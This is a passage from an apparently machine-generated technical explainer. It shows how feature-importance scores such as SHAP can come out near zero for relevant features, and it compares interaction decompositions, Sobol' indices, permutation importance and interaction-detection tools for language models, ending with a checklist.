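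A pairwise matrix has no entry for an interaction among three features, so it spreads the interaction over the other entries. With three features in total, the row for x₁ receives a quarter of the three-way interaction in each of its two off-diagonal entries and minus a sixth on the diagonal. These parts can cancel the lower-order effects. Take

f = x₁ − 3x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃

at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The diagonal entry for x₁ is 1 − 6/6 = 0, and both off-diagonal entries are −3/2 + 6/4 = 0. The whole row is zero, yet setting x₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

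Three-way interactions also occur in trained models. In Hiabu and colleagues' model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day and the temperature interact more strongly on non-working days.

### Adding up absolute components

The functional decomposition avoids this problem because it lists every main effect and interaction separately. For the three-feature function, the components that include x₁ are 1, −3, −3 and 6. Hiabu and colleagues' importance measure differs from mean absolute SHAP only in taking absolute values before adding the shares:

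Mean absolute SHAP: E| Σ mₛ/|S| |

Absolute components: E[ Σ |mₛ|/|S| ]

Both sums run over all sets S that include the feature. At (1, −1), x₁'s two shares each have an absolute value of 1, so its score is 2 instead of 0.

The two measures can also rank features differently over a whole data set. Suppose we add a third independent feature to the function, with the term 1.2x₃, and all features are normally distributed. x₃ scores 0.96 by either measure because it has no interactions. It ranks above x₁ and x₂ by mean absolute SHAP value (0.93 each) but below them by absolute components (1.43 each).

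The number of components doubles with each additional feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to about a million for 20. Hiabu and colleagues reduce the work for tree models by decomposing each tree separately. In their five-feature example, one tree uses two features and another uses the remaining three, so decomposing them separately takes 10 averages instead of 31. Their R package, glex, does this for xgboost models and random planted forests. When a model has many features and isn't a sum of such small parts, they consider the full decomposition infeasible.

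A feature that the model ignores has no components, so its score is always zero. But the score can overstate how much a feature matters, because effects that offset each other in the model's output still count in full. Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the usual additive measures, theirs does not follow from a theoretical requirement.

### First-order and total indices

Squaring also prevents cancellation. Sobol' indices, which engineers use to find the inputs that matter most in a simulation, divide the variance of a function's output among its components. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, give the two main versions for a feature i:

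First-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

When features are independent, a feature's first-order index covers only its main effect, while its total index also covers every interaction that includes it. The difference between the two is the share of the variance that comes from those interactions.

In the example, the components x₁, x₂ and 2x₁x₂ have variances of 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The first-order index of x₁ is therefore 1/6, and its total index is (1 + 4)/6 = 5/6. The best prediction without x₁ is x₂, and the total index is the share of the variance that this prediction leaves unexplained.

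A total index of zero is strong evidence that a feature has no influence, because variances can't be negative and so can't cancel when averaged. The average variance is zero only if the output stays constant as xᵢ changes, except in cases with probability zero. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) includes this exception in its definition of dependence. For example, if a model's output changed only when a continuous feature was exactly 2.5, the feature's total index would still be zero. A first-order index of zero is much weaker evidence, since the feature may act entirely through interactions.

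Estimating the total indices of all d features takes (d + 1)N model evaluations, where N is the number of sampled inputs. With 20 features and 1,000 samples, that is 21,000. One common estimator redraws a single feature, squares the change in output, and takes half the average over the samples. If the output doesn't depend on the feature, every change is exactly zero, so sampling error can't make the feature look influential. The estimate can still miss a feature that matters only on rare inputs if the sample doesn't include them. The index covers the whole input distribution, so it doesn't explain any single prediction.

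Dependence between features makes a small total index harder to interpret. In Hart and Gremaud's example, f = x₁ + x₂ and the features have correlation ρ. A covariance-based version of the indices gives each feature a first-order index of (1 + ρ)/2 and the interaction an index of −ρ. If ρ = 0.98, each feature's total index is 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the positive first-order index and the negative interaction index nearly cancel. The two features together have a total index of 1, but each looks dispensable on its own because the other can substitute for it.

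A similar calculation with squares works for a single prediction. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists a score called influence, which equals a quarter of the feature's mean squared marginal contribution when all sets have equal weight. It is zero only if every marginal contribution is zero. At (1, −1), x₁ contributes 1 and −1, so its influence is 0.25. In the three-feature function, where the whole row of the interaction matrix was zero, x₁ contributes 1, −2, −2 and 1, so its influence is 0.625.

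### Changing the feature directly

The simplest check is to change x₁ while holding x₂ at −1. The output falls from −1 at x₁ = 0 to −2 at x₁ = 1 and −3 at x₁ = 2. These outputs are points on one individual conditional expectation curve, and each takes one model evaluation. Trying several values helps because an output that rises and then falls can be the same at two of them.

The next table compares the checks at (1, −1) and at two other inputs.

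| Check on x₁ | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Main effect and interaction share | 1 and −1 | 1 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Sum of absolute shares | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Influence | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Change in output per unit of x₁ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At (1, −0.5), no change to x₁ alone would alter the prediction, so the other checks wrongly flag x₁ if the question is whether changing it would help. At (0, −1), changing x₁ would alter the output, but these checks miss it because x₁ is at its average value. The direct check is correct for both inputs, but it would miss x₁ at (1, −0.5) if the question were whether the model uses x₁ at all.

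Standard permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when the feature's column is shuffled over the whole data set. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model and squared error, this rise equals twice the total index before the index is divided by the variance. In the example, it is 2 × 5 = 10. If x₁ were instead replaced by its mean of zero, a common form of ablation, the average squared change in the prediction would be 5.

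For an imperfect model, effects can cancel in the prediction error, as they can in a SAGE value. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the true outcome is also +1 or −1 but unrelated to x₁. The average squared error is 2 before and after shuffling x₁, so permutation importance is zero even though x₁ determines every prediction. The average squared change in the predictions, however, is 2. Calculating it requires no true outcomes and only one extra model evaluation per row.

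Permutation also produces unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that its results can then mislead if the model is flexible. In *MDA for random forests* (2021), Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet find three different definitions of permutation importance in popular random-forest software. They prove that the three converge to different quantities, which include a term that grows with the dependence between features. The measure targets the total index when features are independent, but it may rank the wrong ones highly when they are dependent.

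Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted shuffle. It converts each feature to a normal scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the results back. If the features are jointly normal on the new scale, the shuffled rows follow the same distribution as the original data. Because it shuffles only the errors, the method measures only information that the other features lack. For f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ with x₁ and x₂ always equal, the prediction errors are all zero, so the restricted shuffle changes nothing and misses the function's dependence on x₁, which an ordinary shuffle reveals.

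### Features that can replace each other

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that SHAP detects. In the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), each input has a SHAP value of ½ against a baseline of zero, but the output changes only if both are set to 0. Testing every pair of d features this way takes d(d − 1)/2 evaluations, or 4,950 for 100 features, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test.

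*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, from a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered a variant of the trolley problem only 8% of the time, even though the right answer was obvious. SHAP values pointed to the individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. An interaction method instead identified "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" as a group. When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly.

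Some software looks for features that are likely substitutes. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that compares two features' SHAP values and interaction values over a data set. In the paper's test, the method gave two identical columns a redundancy of 100%. But the method measures redundancy as a share of the feature's own SHAP importance, so redundancy is undefined for a feature that scores zero everywhere. For such a feature, correlations between the columns are a better guide to which features to change together.

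### Interactions in large models

An input to a language model can have hundreds of words, far too many for an exact decomposition. Recent tools estimate the largest interactions from a sample of masked inputs, in which some words are hidden. They fit a simpler function to the model's outputs on these inputs and read the interactions from that function.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs with about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses the masks so that an error-correcting code, similar to those used in communications, can identify which words belong to each large interaction. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output on new masked inputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods without interactions. It needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features.

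ProxySPEX reduces this by a factor of about ten. Butler and colleagues observed that large interactions usually come with large effects for smaller groups of the same features, a pattern that boosted decision trees learn well. They fit such trees to the model's outputs and extract the interactions from them. On four data sets, with inputs of up to 512 words, this method was 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit. It does worse when features matter only as a group, with no effects from smaller groups. The method also works on internal components such as attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads it chose reduced accuracy less than removing those chosen by a linear fit. Interactions between heads were stronger in later layers.

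The newest of these tools is ProxySHAP (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*). It also fits boosted trees, but calculates their interactions exactly and much faster. Across 54 data sets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method, often by orders of magnitude. It can handle more than 1,000 features. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it gave better explanations than the alternatives with between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs per image-caption pair.

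ProxySHAP can also estimate what the trees got wrong and correct for it. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for n features and interactions of up to k features. With 100 features, that means far more than 100 samples for pairwise interactions and far more than 10,000 for three-way interactions. With fewer samples, noise in the correction can make the estimates worse.

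The reported accuracy of these tools is an average over many interactions, so any particular small value may be wrong. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives an interaction of exactly zero to any two features that never appear on the same path through a tree. The sample may simply have been too small for the trees to learn the interaction. The estimates are most useful for choosing which features to change together, since testing one group takes only a few more model runs.

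### What to do about a near-zero score

1. Compare the feature's value with the baseline or the background average. If they are close, recalculate the score with a different reference.
2. Change the feature alone at the input in question, using several realistic values. If the output changes by an amount that matters for the decision, the feature is relevant there, whatever its score.
3. If the output stays the same, change the feature together with correlated features or with partners suggested by an interaction tool.
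4. To find out why the score is small, calculate the feature's row of the interaction matrix and its cancellation ratio. If the whole row is close to zero, check the feature's influence or its higher-order components.
5. To judge the feature over the whole data set, shuffle its column and average the squared changes in the predictions. If they are large, repeat this with a restricted shuffle to see whether they depend on unrealistic inputs.
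6. Before removing the feature, retrain the model without it and compare the prediction errors on new data. Test features that could replace each other as a group.
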